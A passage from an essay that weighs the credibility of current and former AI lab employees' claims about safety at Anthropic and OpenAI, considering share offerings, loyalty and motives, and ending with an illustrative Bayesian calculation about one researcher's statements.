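Coxon's denial that he was marketing proves little, since a marketer would say the same. The shares he gave up and what he wrote are better evidence. An advertisement might hint that a product is dangerously powerful, but it wouldn't accuse the company selling it of gambling with its customers' lives. The marketing charge is therefore a reason to check claims about how capable unreleased models are, especially when executives make them, but a poor objection to claims that a lab has been careless. Coxon may still have given Anthropic some publicity by telling more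 than 100 million people that it was building superhuman systems, but this doesn't mean he intended to.

A different version of the charge is that Anthropic profits from looking careful. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". It accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. Mint reports that the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. But the signatories included both supporters and opponents of faster AI development, so they probably did not share a single motive.

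It is easy to confirm that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but much harder to tell whether its reputation swayed investors. Investors' confidence was certainly valuable to the company, since its shares began trading the next day, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

### What the share offerings change

A company about to sell shares has to persuade investors that it is fast without looking reckless, which could bring lawsuits or regulation. In its filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Such a company also has to warn investors about what could go wrong. Fortune (2026) noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to disclose risks in their prospectuses, perhaps including existential ones.

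A statement that safety comes first therefore needs more support than usual in the months around an offering. Huamani reported in September that OpenAI was preparing its own offering, so the same caution applies to its recent promises. An announcement that safety will delay a product is more credible because it could lower the share price. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run. By then, a fall in the share price couldn't reduce the money it had already raised, though it could still have made its executives and staff poorer. The delay was probably a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in October.

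### The motives of people who stay

An Anthropic employee who publicly criticised the company that autumn risked lowering the value of their own and their colleagues' shares. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks still agreed with much of Coxon's warning, which makes them more persuasive than colleagues who had the same financial interest and defended the company.

Loyalty can influence people as much as money. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe were apparently among the few OpenAI employees who didn't sign the 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman. All four had left by the following May. Four departures barely change the average opinion at a company with hundreds of employees, but they matter more to a reporter looking for someone on the safety staff who will contradict the chief executive.

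Companies have reason to encourage loyalty. Wiblin argues that they fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need. Managers who worry about this will want to reassure staff that the company is behaving well, and most staff would presumably like to believe them.

The motivated reasoning that Zarkesh recognised in himself after leaving Anthropic doesn't depend on money either. His colleagues were intelligent and well-meaning, and they shared many of his biases, which made those biases hard to notice. An employee surrounded by such colleagues might sincerely tell a reporter that Anthropic has to hurry because OpenAI is reckless. The reporter could reasonably accept that Anthropic is hurrying but should look for other evidence about OpenAI. People who leave can make the opposite error. A researcher who has given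 up a fortune on principle will naturally want to believe that the principle required it, and publishing a letter makes second thoughts harder to admit.

### A friendly account of speed

Some people who leave describe the pace with pride. Calvin French-Owen was an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*. Three weeks after leaving, he published an affectionate essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, in which he wrote that there had been no personal drama and that the work might well draw him back.

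Much of French-Owen's essay is about Codex, a coding agent he helped launch. A team of about 17 people built it in seven weeks. When the team needed more engineers to meet the launch date, two joined the next day. French-Owen returned early from paternity leave, worked until 11 or midnight most nights and was back in the office at seven. The night before the launch, five team members stayed up until 4 a.m. to get the software running, then returned for an announcement at eight.

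French-Owen's account supports what OpenAI's critics say about pace, even though he is sympathetic to the company. He may have exaggerated the hours, since former start-up founders like to tell stories about long nights. But a reader who suspected Saunders or Leike of inventing the hurry out of bitterness would find it hard to suspect French-Owen of the same.

He explains the hurry differently. In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent during 2025. By February the team was "feeling the pressure to launch", because the models had become really useful for coding and new coding tools were multiplying. Staff paid close attention to Meta, Google and Anthropic, he wrote, but he doesn't say that any of them determined the date. He gives much of the credit to a culture in which people act on ideas without asking permission. He also warns against generalising, since some teams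 sprinted constantly while others worked at a steadier pace. Race pressure could explain the rush, but his account fits equally well with ambitious people excited by a product that had started to work.

French-Owen also disputes the idea that OpenAI neglected safety. He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics, and that many people worked on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Fewer worked on theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. These claims need independent support more than the rest of the essay does, because he liked his colleagues and might want to work with them again. His job was also to build a product, and he doesn't say how long anyone had to test Codex for safety, or whether that was enough time, while the engineers were sprinting.

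### Two claims by the same man

Coxon said in his interview with Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also warned that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners", which implies that Anthropic would. He was frightened and had just resigned in protest, which gave him two motives to accuse the company. The warning fits those motives, so it is weak evidence, but his statement that he had seen no such compromise goes against them and remains credible.

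Some invented probabilities illustrate the difference this makes. A neutral former employee who had seen a compromise might have a 20% chance of telling a reporter they hadn't, perhaps out of loyalty. For Coxon, who badly needed an example, 2% seems more realistic. Suppose that either of them, if they had seen nothing, would have a 50% chance of saying so. After hearing each deny seeing a compromise, a reader who started with even odds would put the chance that the neutral employee had seen one at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.50) = 29%, and the chance that Coxon had at 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.50) = 4%.

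The effect on the warning is the reverse. Suppose either of them would give it 90% of the time if Anthropic were going to cut corners. If it weren't, the neutral employee might still give the warning 30% of the time. Coxon might give it 80% of the time, because he argues from competition in general rather than from something he saw.

| | If a neutral employee says it | If Coxon says it |
|---|---|---|
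| "I haven't seen a compromise": chance that the speaker saw one | 29% | 4% |
| "Racing companies have to cut corners": chance that Anthropic will | 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.30) = 75% | 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.80) = 53% |

Coxon's motives make his admission more believable than a neutral person's would be, although it covers only what he could see in four months of pretraining research. The same motives leave his warning with very little value as evidence, so it raises a reader's confidence in what it claims only from 50% to 53%. Anthropic may still cut corners, but a reader would need its test plans or a witness who doesn't share Coxon's fears to find out.
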